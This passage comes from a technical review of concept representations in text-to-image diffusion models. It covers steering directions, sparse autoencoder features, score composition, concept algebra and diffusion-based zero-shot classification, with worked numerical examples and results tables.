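SDXL has a U-Net and the other three models have diffusion transformers, so a fixed direction can be quite effective in newer designs too, at least when it acts on the prompt. HyCon usually does better, but often by a small margin, and on FLUX.1 the two judges disagree about which method wins. On ordinary prompts, the flat method scored better on a standard measure of image quality for Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and HyCon scored better for SDXL and FLUX.1.

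Some of the improvement over no steering has little to do with hyperbolic geometry. Three of the models also use a text encoder called T5, which has no hyperbolic version, so Briglia and colleagues reduced its influence. In a separate test, that change lowered the nudity rate from about 34 percent to about 10 percent. Steering in hyperbolic space can also still affect concepts other than the target. In a retrieval test, moving captions toward "snow" raised their top-ten score for "sea" from 0.07 to 0.40.

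A more basic limitation of HyCon as a challenge to directions in the denoiser is that all of its curved geometry lies in the text embeddings. After each edit, a small adapter converts the hyperbolic vector into an ordinary CLIP vector, which an unmodified denoiser receives like any other prompt. The results suggest that a curved path can be a better way to change a prompt. Showing that the denoiser's own activations are curved would require comparing straight and curved paths inside h-space or the blocks of a transformer.

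## The view that concepts are sparse features sharing one space

A layer with 1,280 activations has at most 1,280 mutually perpendicular directions. People have words for far more visual properties than that, and a model such as Stable Diffusion can draw most of them. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, a layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little, as long as only a few of the concepts are present at once. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, describe this hypothesis as the core assumption behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the networks that researchers use to find the overlapping directions.

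The overlaps are small in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in 1,280 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so a readout for one feature picks up roughly 3 percent of the strength of any other active feature. If ten others are active at the same strength, their contributions partly cancel and typically total about 9 percent of the signal. If 5,000 are active, the total is about twice the signal and the readout is useless, so superposition depends on sparsity.

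On this view, each concept still has a vector, but there are thousands of vectors, and most are inactive for any given picture. If this is right, mean differences may be impure partly because the subtraction mixes several features. That would explain why Haas and colleagues' glasses direction also changed age.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two activations and represents three features as directions of length 1: "dog" is (1, 0), "snow" is (0, 1) and "cartoon" is (0.6, 0.8). Each active feature contributes its strength times its direction, and the layer's activations are the sum of these contributions. A natural dense readout for each feature uses that feature's direction as the weights.

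| What is present | Activations | Dog readout | Snow readout | Cartoon readout | Largest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog at strength 5 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 3 | dog 5 |
| Snow at strength 5 | (0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 4 | snow 5 |
| Cartoon at strength 5 | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 5 | cartoon 5 |
| Dog at 3 and snow at 4 | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 5 | cartoon 5 |

In the third row, only the cartoon style is present, yet the dense readout gives 3 for dog and 4 for snow. Different weights don't fix this, because a readout that gives the correct strength for a dog and zero for snow must have the weights (1, 0), which give 3 for the cartoon.

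A sparse code assumes that few features are active. The activations (3, 4) could come from a dog at 3 plus snow at 4, or from a cartoon at 5. The sparse code uses the second explanation because it needs only one feature. Here, keeping only the largest readout finds that explanation, and this rule gives the right answer in the first three rows.

It fails in the fourth row, where a dog in snow produces the same activations as a cartoon, so no readout of this layer could distinguish the two. A real layer has many more dimensions and its features can overlap much less, so such collisions should be rarer, but they are still possible.

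A concept in superposition can still be explicit by the linear standard. A linear probe with weights of 1 and −1 gives a positive total for the dog and a negative total for snow or a cartoon, as long as only one feature is active at a time. Training a probe requires labelled examples for each concept, whereas an SAE searches for all the features at once without labels.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

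An SAE has an encoder, which turns a layer's activations $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $s$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from that list. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, write the two parts as

$$s = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}}\big), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction $h'$ is an offset plus a weighted sum of a few directions. Training adjusts the SAE's matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ to bring $h'$ close to $h$ and leaves the diffusion model unchanged.

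Without a further constraint, the SAE could use every feature for every input. The older way to prevent this is an *L1 penalty*, which charges for the total strength in use:

$$L = \lVert h - h'\rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_i |s_i|$$

With this penalty, $\sigma$ is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. In the example, the penalty is 7γ for explaining (3, 4) as a dog in snow and 5γ for explaining it as a cartoon, so training favours the cartoon. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths, without making the code sparser. The penalty also biases the strengths downward. For the cartoon alone, the loss is $(5 - s)^2 + \gamma s$, which is lowest at $s = 5 - \gamma/2$, so with γ = 1 the SAE would give the cartoon a strength of 4.5 instead of 5.

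*TopK* SAEs avoid the penalty by keeping the $k$ largest strengths and setting the others to zero. This fixes the number of active features directly, but an empty sky gets as many as a crowded street. Tinaz and colleagues found some features that were active only in particular corners or along the borders of images, whatever the images showed. They suspect the SAE uses these to reduce its error when it can't find $k$ meaningful concepts.

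Both kinds of SAE tend to produce *dead features*, which stop activating on any input. A common remedy is to add a second loss, which trains the features that have been inactive longest to reconstruct the error the other features leave.

An SAE is trained to produce sparse codes, so it returns one for any activations. A sparse code is therefore not evidence that the diffusion model uses superposition, and a second training run might divide up the same activations differently. The evidence has to come from what the features respond to and how changing them affects the image.

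### Naming the features

In most of this work, the SAE processes each cell of the spatial grid separately, so every feature has a map of where it is active. To name a feature, researchers generate many images and look at those where its average activation is highest. If these all contain umbrellas and its maps cover the umbrellas, "umbrella" is a reasonable name.

Explaining thousands of features by hand takes too long. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model receives a feature's top images, with the active areas painted blue, and writes a shared explanation. In a separate role, it receives a single image and classifies whether the explanation fits. Each feature's score is based on the accuracy of these classifications.

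Tinaz and colleagues argue against labeling features with language models because the models miscount objects, misjudge positions and mention things that aren't there, and because the cost limits each label to a few dozen images. They ran object-detection and segmentation models on images generated from 40,000 prompts. They gave a feature an object's name if the feature's active area and the object's outline had an *intersection over union* above 0.5, meaning that the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. This works for dogs and churches but not for styles, which have no outline, so they chose the style features partly by looking at the images that activated them most strongly.

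All these labels describe a feature at its strongest. They may fit its weaker activations less well.

### Features in a one-step model

Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that its makers compressed to generate images in one to four steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention. They removed the contribution of each block in turn and chose the four whose removal changed the picture most. They then trained a separate TopK SAE with 5,120 features on each chosen block's update, which is its output minus its input. Images from 1.5 million prompts, each giving a 16 by 16 grid of vectors, supplied 384 million training vectors per block.

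The four blocks seem to have different roles:

| Block | Place in the U-Net | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | shrinking half | overall composition |
| mid.0 | narrow middle | unclear, with many features tied to positions |
| up.0.0 | enlarging half | local details |
| up.0.1 | enlarging half | colour, texture and style |

In an image of a sloth professor at a barbecue party, turning off one composition feature removed the strings of lights in the background, and turning off another removed the umbrellas and tents. Features in the style block changed shadows, glowing lights and the colour of the sloth's hair. When Surkov and colleagues activated style features with an empty prompt, the model produced pictures that looked like textures.

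The weak result for mid.0 is surprising because Kwon and colleagues, in their work on h-space, found that the U-Net's narrow middle was the best place to edit. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since Kwon and colleagues changed all the activations there, mostly in models that generate a single kind of image, while these SAEs cover only what one block adds. Still, the two results show that a layer can be central to concepts in one diffusion model and much less so in another.

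To measure the effects, Surkov and colleagues built the benchmark RIEBench. It has 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a pig in place of a bunny, and an image is generated for each prompt from the same noise. A segmentation model marks the pig and the bunny. The method then adds the features most characteristic of the pig to the bunny's generation, and usually subtracts those most characteristic of the bunny. A good transfer moves the image closer to the pig prompt, as measured by CLIP, while changing little else.

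SAE features did better on this trade-off than the blocks' individual neurons in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often moved elsewhere instead. SAE features also beat directly transferring the difference in activations in the same eight categories, but Surkov and colleagues call that simple baseline "highly effective". As the researchers transferred more features, the SAE edits' results approached the baseline's. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that individual features have recognizable effects than that editing requires a sparse code.

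Features learned from one-step generation also worked in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in the original SDXL, which uses 20 or more steps. SDXL uses classifier-free guidance, which combines a pass with the prompt and a pass with an empty prompt, so a feature's effect depends on which pass receives it. Suppose a feature changes each pass's noise prediction by δ. Adding it to both passes changes the guided prediction by only δ, because the two changes cancel in the difference that the guidance weight $w$ multiplies. Adding it to the prompted pass alone gives $w\delta$. Adding it to the prompted pass and subtracting it from the empty-prompt pass gives $(2w - 1)\delta$, or 14δ if $w$ is 7.5. Surkov and colleagues saw this with a "tiger texture" feature, which left no visible texture when they added it to both passes, even at double strength, and worked best when they subtracted it from the empty-prompt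 pass.

### Layout first, style later

A one-step model can't show how concepts develop during generation, so Tinaz and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the first, middle and last of 50 steps. They trained a separate SAE for each combination of step, guidance pass and block, using three blocks in and around the narrow middle of the U-Net. Each SAE had 5,120 features, of which 10 or 20 could be active at a position.

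They tested whether the features at each step predict where objects will appear in the finished picture. For each grid cell, they converted the names of the most active features into Word2Vec embeddings, which place words with related meanings close together. Cells whose embeddings were close enough to that of a noun in the prompt formed the predicted outline of that object. They compared this prediction with a segmentation model's outline of the object in the finished image.

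At the first step, features from the middle block reached an average intersection over union of about 0.26 on 5,000 test prompts. Two outlines of equal size score 0.26 when they share about 41 percent of their area, so the prediction is rough, but it is still striking because the model's estimate of the clean image at this step shows no sign of the scene. Some of the overlap might come from common patterns of composition, such as palm trees tending to appear in the background, rather than from anything specific to the picture. The score rose by the middle step and then levelled off, and the outlines became more specific. For one church, the outline at the last step left out the doors and windows, which apparently had their own features by then.

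Tinaz and colleagues then changed features in the middle block to see when they could still alter the layout. They tried to confine each of ten objects, such as a bee and a book, to a chosen quarter of the image by strengthening its features there and weakening them elsewhere. To change the style, they strengthened a feature for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes across the whole grid, and counted an edit as successful if the image's CLIP similarity to the target increased at all.

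| Stage of generation | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit successful | Average change in CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | +0.007 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | +0.021 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | +0.006 |

An object would be in the correct quarter of the picture 25 percent of the time by chance. The interventions could therefore move objects reliably only in the early stage. They were ten times as strong in that stage as in the middle stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. However, the middle-stage interventions already distorted the picture without moving the objects, which suggests that making them stronger would not have helped much.

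The success rates for style are less informative than they look, because even a tiny increase in similarity counts as a success. Late edits succeeded 78 percent of the time by this measure but altered only fine texture. Early edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. The middle stage stands out more clearly in the size of the change, which is about three times as large as in the other two stages. This timing fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that style edits in h-space need a longer editing interval than smile edits.

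### What different layers and noise levels carry

Tinaz and colleagues found layout information in all three blocks they examined. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram report that layers differ more in how finely they distinguish one kind of object from another. They added noise to real photographs, passed them through several diffusion models with an empty prompt, and averaged each layer's activations over the whole image. They then decomposed the averages using SAEs with 32 active features. Because no prompt described the photographs, information about their contents had to come from the noisy images.

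In Stable Diffusion 1.5, features from the network's narrow middle grouped photographs of pets by pose and arrangement, such as animals on a blanket or dogs in profile. Features from up_ft1, a layer in the enlarging half, corresponded to breeds such as Persian cats and Newfoundland dogs. In the next layer, features mostly corresponded to textures such as grass.

Kim and colleagues checked this pattern by training a small classifier on each layer. At a low noise level (step 25 of 1,000), it correctly identified the breed in 70 percent of pet photographs using the middle layer and 89 percent using up_ft1. With DiT, a diffusion transformer, accuracy also reached 89 percent at the 14th block and was slightly lower at the tenth. The classifier is itself a convolutional network, so these figures don't show that breed is explicit by the linear standard.

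They also measured the SAE features directly, by computing how much the class labels varied among the ten images that activated each feature most. The labels varied least in the middle layer for Caltech-101, a collection of objects with very different shapes, and in up_ft1 for pets. The best noise level was step 25 for pets and step 200 for Caltech-101, probably because heavier noise hides the details that separate breeds but leaves overall shapes intact. The measure is crude because it takes the standard deviation of class numbers, whose order means little. The classifiers' accuracy is better evidence for the same pattern.

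### One dictionary for many steps

Surkov and colleagues' results suggest that one dictionary can work for all the steps of a run. Their features still explained most of the variation in activations at later steps, and the set of active features changed little after the first few steps. But this stability makes it hard to tell when a feature first appeared. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each step, which makes features hard to follow across steps because feature 1,722 at one step has no built-in connection to feature 1,722 at the next.

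One compromise is to join the activations from all steps into one long vector and train a single SAE on it, so that each feature has a time course. However, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues point out in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) that most of a layer's activation at one step can be predicted from the step before. When something new appears, the feature that describes it must also account for its continued presence at every later step, so most features end up spread over the whole run.

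Their solution is to subtract the predictable part before training the SAE. A linear fit predicts the activations $a_i$ at each selected step from those at the previous one, and the SAE receives the first activations followed by the remainders:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad z = [a_0, r_1, \dots, r_5]$$

For example, suppose a layer's activation along some direction is 0, 0, 4, 2 and 1 at five successive steps, and the fit predicts that each value will be half the previous one. Subtracting these predictions leaves 0, 0, 4, 0 and 0, so a feature can describe the change with a single entry at the third step. Running the fit forward from that entry recovers the feature's full time course of 0, 0, 4, 2 and 1.

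Yeung and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,840 features on middle-block activations at six steps, using 50,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. In 64 percent of the residualized features, at least three fifths of the change occurred in one transition between steps, compared with 4 percent of the features in an SAE trained on the joined raw activations. Part of this gap depends on measuring change relative to the linear fit. When they measured change as a plain difference between steps, the figures were 59 and 37 percent.

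A test with known timing avoids this difficulty. The prompt changed at one of four steps during generation, for instance from a cat to a tiger. A linear classifier was used to predict which step it was from the change in the SAE's features, with chance accuracy at 25 percent.

| What the SAE was trained on | One feature spans all steps | Correct, all features | Correct, five features | Share of raw variance explained |
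|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined steps, predictable part removed | yes | 45% | 40% | 0.47 |
| Joined steps, raw | yes | 31% | 33% | 0.58 |
| Each step separately, predictable part removed | no | 63% | 42% | 0.44 |
| All steps, one shared dictionary | yes | 35% | 32% | 0.53 |

When the classifier can use every feature, it identifies the step best from the separate SAEs, partly because each of their features belongs to a single step. When it can use only the five most informative features, the separate SAEs are barely better than the residualized SAE. The residualized SAE reconstructs the original activations less well than the SAE trained on raw activations, but it explains more of the variance in what changes between steps (31 percent compared with 18 percent).

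The method also worked on the DiT diffusion transformer, where Yeung and colleagues switched the class label instead of a prompt. Using five features, it located the switch 62 percent of the time. A shared dictionary whose encoder also received the step number located it 54 percent of the time, and the chance rate was one third. These tests cover one layer per model and one trained SAE per design. They show when a feature changes, but don't establish what it means or how it affects the picture.

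### Few active features in a large transformer

Shabalin and colleagues applied SAEs to a much larger model, FLUX.1 Schnell, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters that can generate an image in one step. Their main dictionary, for layer 18, had 64,000 features, with 64 active at a time. At first, more than 99 percent of the features were dead, although the SAEs still explained over 60 percent of the variance in the activations.

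Features died because a few dozen directions in the layer hold most of the variance, so an SAE can greatly reduce its error by representing only those directions. Before training, Shabalin and colleagues rescaled the activations so that all directions varied equally, which brought the share of dead features below 30 percent. Rescaling also gives more weight to rarely used directions with little variance, which may matter for a concept even though leaving them out barely affects the SAE's error at the original scale.

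The automated scores were generally higher for these features than for individual neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well. Shabalin and colleagues also tested ITDA, a different kind of dictionary whose entries are activation vectors taken from the data. It scored about as well as the SAE. When inspected by eye, however, the ITDA entries tended to pick out colours, textures and regions, while the SAE features more often matched objects such as hats and faces. Any pattern that a vision-language model can describe consistently can score well, so the scores don't distinguish between the two kinds of pattern.

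Steering with a feature often produced the effect that its top images suggested, but only if the prompt was already related to that effect. An anime-style feature changed the output for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues applied it during the first five of seven steps, because steering at every step caused visible artifacts. The dependence on the prompt is a problem for the simplest version of the view, in which adding a feature's direction produces the concept wherever it is added. The researchers suggest that an image may have a local set of features, and that steering works only within that set.

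### Testing 150 dictionaries

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how far these problems depend on the way an SAE is trained. They trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, covering five layers of each model, five ways of preparing the activations and three ways of enforcing sparsity: L1, TopK and JumpReLU, which switches a feature off unless its activation exceeds a learned threshold.

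An SAE can reconstruct activations well while leaving most of its dictionary unused. One TopK SAE explained 99.97 percent of the variance at layer 2 of Nitro with 1.5 percent of its features. A high reconstruction score alone is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found many concepts. Subtracting the average activation before training usually increased the share of features used.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether a short text could retrieve a useful feature without anyone naming the features first. For each feature that was active in at least 64 different images, they cut out the image patches with the highest activations and encoded them with SigLIP 2, which, like CLIP, places images and texts in a shared space. They used the average of these encodings, weighted by activation, as the feature's label. Searching directly with the encoding of "red dress" might return a feature for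 dresses of any colour. They got better results by searching with the encoding of "red dress" minus that of "dress".

To steer the model, they added the direction of the single best match to the activations in the region of the target object. The benchmark had 1,000 cases, with 100 target concepts, such as a colour or a material, in ten settings each. Some prompts left the attribute open, and others specified a conflicting one. They measured success by how much steering raised SigLIP 2's score for the match between the target text and the edited region.

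As a reference, Xu and colleagues generated a second image from a prompt that included the target attribute, then used the full difference in activations between the two images as the steering direction. The third model in the table is the multi-step SANA model from which SANA-Sprint was derived, and they reused SANA-Sprint's dictionaries for it. Gains and outside changes are multiplied by 1,000.

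| Model | Gain, reference | Gain, one feature from the best dictionary | Share of reference gain | Change outside the region, reference | Change outside the region, one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 33.4 | 86% | 147 | 166 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 22.6 | 78% | 60 | 54–55 |
| SANA | 34.8 | 30.0 | 86% | 219 | 242 |

Averaged over all 15 dictionaries tested on each model, the shares were 79, 69 and 82 percent. A single direction, found among thousands through a text search, can thus produce much of the effect of a direction built specifically for the edit.

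However, these gains are larger than a user would get by choosing one steering strength in advance, because Xu and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each case and reported the highest gain. They did the same for the reference, so the comparison is fair. They also used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the results, so any peculiarity in how it matches texts with images could raise the score of a retrieved feature.

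The edits were not consistently local either. On both SANA models, the single feature changed the area outside the target region more than the reference did, but produced a smaller gain inside the region. In one example, doubling the steering strength did not improve the target and nearly doubled the change elsewhere. Xu and colleagues suggest this is probably because the search selects a feature by the patches that activate it, while the side effects depend on how its direction affects the rest of the network.

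## The view that concepts lie in the denoising process, not in a stored vector

Steering with a direction or an SAE feature works only because it changes what the denoiser predicts. A third group of researchers locates concepts in these predictions. In their view, "smiling" is a change in how likely the model is to produce each picture, and the network need not store a vector for it.

The *score* carries this change. It is the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image, so it points in the direction in which a small change to the image would raise that log-probability fastest. As Du, Durkan and colleagues explain in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023), the denoiser's noise prediction gives the score up to a scale factor:

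$$s(x_t) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

With a prompt $c$ as input, the denoiser gives a second score, $s(x_t \mid c)$, for pictures that fit the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the two differ by

$$s(x_t \mid c) - s(x_t) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(c \mid x_t)$$

This difference points toward noisy images that fit the prompt better, and classifier-free guidance multiplies it by the weight $w$. In the third view, a concept is the full set of these differences, one for every noisy image at every noise level. The difference for "smiling" can point in different directions for two faces, so the same vector doesn't have to work for both.

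### Adding two concepts

If concepts are changes in a distribution, arithmetic on scores should combine them. Take "smiling" as $c_1$ and "wearing glasses" as $c_2$, and assume that they are independent given the image. This assumption is milder than it sounds. Smiles and glasses may go together among the people in the training data, but once we have the picture in front of us, learning that it shows glasses tells us nothing more about whether it shows a smile. Bayes' rule then gives

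$$p(x \mid c_1, c_2) \propto p(x)\,p(c_1 \mid x)\,p(c_2 \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid c_1)\,p(x \mid c_2)}{p(x)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the gradient removes the constants:

$$s(x \mid c_1, c_2) = s(x) + \big[s(x \mid c_1) - s(x)\big] + \big[s(x \mid c_2) - s(x)\big]$$

The joint score is the unconditional score plus each concept's difference from it.

An "image" with a single value $x$ is enough to check this. The normal distribution $N(\mu, v)$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, has the score $-(x-\mu)/v$.

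| Distribution | Score | Difference from unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, N(0, 1) | −x | – |
| Concept one, N(1, 1/2) | 2 − 2x | 2 − x |
| Concept two, N(1/2, 1/2) | 1 − 2x | 1 − x |
| Both concepts, by the rule | 3 − 3x | 3 − 2x |

The last score equals $-(x-1)/(1/3)$, which is the score of N(1, 1/3). The mean is as high as concept one's, even though concept two's is only 1/2, because the rule counts the unconditional pull toward 0 only once. Each concept's own distribution already includes that pull. Without it, concept one pulls toward 2 and concept two toward 1. The three pulls toward 0, 2 and 1 are equally strong, so they balance at 1.

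*Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) applied this idea to full images. Its method combines sentences, objects, relations between objects and facial attributes without further training, and has operations for conjunction and negation. The method had limited success with diffusion models trained on different datasets.

Scores alone aren't enough to combine concepts with "or". The score of an even mixture of two distributions is $(p_1 s_1 + p_2 s_2)/(p_1 + p_2)$, which requires the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, but an ordinary denoiser supplies only the scores $s_1$ and $s_2$. Du and colleagues therefore also trained denoisers that model the log-probability itself, up to a constant. Adding scores also can't specify how two objects are related. Adding the scores for "a cube" and "a sphere" steers the image toward containing both, but if the cube should be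 on top, one of the prompts has to specify that.

### Why the rule is only approximate in noise

The derivation holds for clean images, but a sampler needs the score at every noise level. Du and colleagues point out that the sum is wrong at intermediate noise levels, because multiplying two distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise to each and then multiplying. Independence also fails for noisy images, because a noisy image could have come from many different clean ones. Learning that the clean image shows glasses changes which faces are likely, and therefore how likely a smile is.

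In the one-value example, when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, the rule gives N(0.85, 0.60), while the correct noisy distribution is N(0.71, 0.67). The rule is exact again in pure noise, because every distribution there is N(0, 1), but the errors in between still affect the result. A deterministic sampler that follows the summed score in very small steps ends with N(1.22, 0.25) instead of N(1, 0.33), so its samples overshoot the correct mean and vary too little.

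Du and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the sampler, not the model. They replace the sampler with a *Markov chain Monte Carlo* method. At each noise level, the new sampler takes repeated small steps along the summed score, adding fresh noise each time, until the samples settle into the distribution that score describes. Then it moves to a lower noise level. The intermediate distributions are still not noisy versions of the target, but the final one is correct. They report clear improvements on several tasks, including text-to-image composition. A failed combination of prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks either concept.

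### Concept algebra

Adding a whole score difference can change more than the intended concept. For example, a prompt for Fauvism may bring in Fauvist painters' preferred subjects as well as their colours. In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) change only the part of the score that belongs to one concept.

"Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models" treats a prompt as a distribution over concepts. In Stable Diffusion, "a portrait of a mathematician" almost always produces men, while "a person" produces both men and women. The paper gives a sufficient condition, *causal separability*, for the score to split into a sum with one term for a concept $Z$, such as style, and another for a concept $W$, such as content. Under this condition, an invertible function assembles the image from one part that depends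 only on $Z$, one that depends only on $W$ and one that is unrelated to either. The probability of the image is then a product with separate factors for $Z$ and $W$, so its logarithm, and therefore the score, is a sum, and each concept has its own subspace of scores.

To edit a concept, they use these steps at each noisy image:

1. Run the denoiser on prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a man" and "a woman".
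2. Subtract the first prediction from the others. The differences span the concept's subspace at this image.
3. Take the prediction for the original prompt and replace its component in that subspace with the component from a new prompt.

If $P_Z$ is the projection onto the subspace, the edited prediction is

$$\epsilon_{\text{edit}} = (I - P_Z)\,\epsilon_{\text{orig}} + P_Z\,\epsilon_{\text{new}}$$

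For example, suppose the model predicts (1, 2) for "a man" and (3, 2) for "a woman". Their difference is (2, 0), so the subspace is the first axis. If the original prompt gives (0, 5) and the new prompt gives (2, 1), the edited prediction is (2, 5). The edit takes the first value from the new prompt and keeps the second from the original.

Wang and colleagues prove that a concept with $L$ possible values needs a subspace of at most $L - 1$ dimensions, so two prompts are enough for a concept with two values. For style, they used a list of 28 styles, from Art Deco to Dutch Golden Age. The method computes the subspace from predictions at one particular noisy image and recalculates it at every step. This is the main difference from a direction in h-space, which is supposed to work across images.

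The test of concept algebra used 49 unlikely pairings of content and style, such as a nuclear power plant in Baroque painting. Ten people compared its images with those made by direct prompting and by adding the style's score without a projection. They preferred concept algebra 48 percent of the time and each alternative 16 percent, and judged all three bad the other 20 percent. The projection evidently helps, although the test covered only seven styles and seven kinds of content.

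Two smaller experiments show the difference between mixing concepts and averaging scores. When Wang and colleagues replaced the sex component for "mathematician" with the one for "person", the model produced both men and women. When they averaged the scores for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", it produced androgynous figures, because averaging two scores gives the score of $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$, which is large only for pictures that are reasonably likely under both prompts.

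In the paper's own counterexample, a subspace for sex built from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass" failed to turn a portrait of a nurse into a male nurse. Male deer have antlers and men don't, so no part of an image represents sex independently of species.

### Bread, sushi and separability

Deer and nurses are an extreme case. *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2024) provides more ordinary ones, with regional cuisine as the concept to edit and the ingredient as the content to keep.

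Some of the edits went wrong. Moving bread into Japanese cuisine produced sushi with a bread-like texture on top. A sandwich became a plate of bread with sushi on it, and chicken in the fast-food style became a chicken-shaped burger. Edits toward Asian cuisine often added chopsticks and side dishes, and edits toward "boiled" or "poached" often changed the surroundings but not the food.

Zeng and colleagues also projected many prompts onto the cuisine subspace and checked whether prompts for the same cuisine formed a cluster. They used the *silhouette score*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are tight and far apart. They calculated it before and after normalizing the vectors for each ingredient. This normalization removes any shift that an ingredient causes in all cuisines.

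| Prompts | Before normalization | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| "[ingredient] in [region] cuisine" | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| "food in [region] cuisine made with [ingredient]" | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Foods with strong regional ties, such as bread and sushi | −0.17 | 0.54 |
| Cooking techniques instead of cuisines, raw chicken | 0.11 | 0.11 |

They interpret a large gap between the two scores as a sign of limited causal separability, but this is doubtful because a perfectly additive score can produce the same gap. Suppose the cuisine subspace is the direction (1, 0), and chicken adds (0.6, 0.8) to the score in every cuisine. Projecting onto (1, 0) then always picks up 0.6 from chicken. The two subspaces overlap even though the concepts don't interact. If the concepts did interact, chicken's contribution would vary by cuisine, and normalization could not remove the effect so neatly.

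The pictures are better evidence of interaction. The way Japanese cuisine changes a dish depends on whether the dish is bread or fish, just as the way sex changes an animal's appearance depends on the species. But some of the difficulty in separating concepts may come from the method. Zeng and colleagues used one prompt per region, which may have made sushi stand for all Japanese food, and they suspect that predictions at the output of the U-Net emphasize texture over meaning. They also warn that biases learned in training can make concepts hard to separate even if they are unrelated in the world. Rephrasing the prompts nearly closed the gap for the same ingredients and cuisines, which supports this. Causal separability therefore depends on the prompts and the model as well as on the two concepts. The low scores for cooking techniques have a different cause, which is that the model barely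 varied its pictures between techniques and so left little for a subspace to capture.

### Sorting images by denoising error

An experimenter can use the same scores to classify an existing photograph. They add noise to it, use the denoiser to predict that noise with the prompt "a photo of a cat", and record the squared error. They repeat this with the same noise for "a photo of a dog" and every other candidate label. They then average each label's error over many noise draws and noise levels, and choose the label with the lowest average.

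This works because the training loss, with suitable weights, bounds how improbable an image is under a given prompt. A low error for "cat" means the photograph is relatively likely among pictures of cats. If all labels are equally common, then by Bayes' rule the most probable label is the one under which the image is most likely.

The earlier example of two normal distributions shows why averaging is necessary. The table gives the squared errors of an ideal denoiser for two noise draws, using an image with the value 1 (the mean of concept one) and $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$.

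| Noise draw | Error with concept one | Error with concept two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.014 |
| −0.5 | 0.055 | 0.346 |
| Average | 0.055 | 0.180 |

Using only the first draw would select the wrong concept. Averaging over many draws corrects this, but testing one photograph against 1,000 labels with 100 draws each takes 100,000 passes through the network.

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li et al., 2023) and *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) applied this procedure to models not trained as classifiers. Clark and Jaini found Stable Diffusion and Imagen competitive with CLIP on many datasets.

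These classifiers are a clear example of an implicit concept, because they identify the class only by comparing errors across prompts, not by reading a class variable from the network. The same information may still be readable from activations, just as Kim and colleagues' classifiers could read pet breeds from them.

### Noise levels and levels of concept

A concept's score differences may matter more at some noise levels than at others. In *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose that higher noise levels correspond to higher-level concepts. They model concepts as a hierarchy of discrete causes, in which a dog's breed explains why certain eyes and fur occur together. Heavy noise destroys evidence of details such as the texture of sand but leaves some evidence of a beach, so the denoiser has to rely on the upper levels of the hierarchy.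 As the noise falls, it can also use the lower levels.

They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by adding words to the prompt partway through its 50 steps. When the starting prompt was a cartoon of a tree, adding "dog" worked at step 0 but not at step 5 or 15, while "wide eyes" still worked at step 5. They concluded that "dog" is the higher-level concept. In another test, they added "sketch" at step 10 and "wide eyes" at step 20, and both appeared. When they reversed the order, the sketch style was missing.

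Kong and colleagues describe the link between their theory and diffusion models as intuitive, and their proofs guarantee nothing about real denoisers. Their experimental results could also have a simpler explanation than a hierarchy of causes. They could reflect how much of the picture has to change, since a dog covers more of it than the dog's eyes do, and a sketch style covers all of it.

### Switching the prompt partway through

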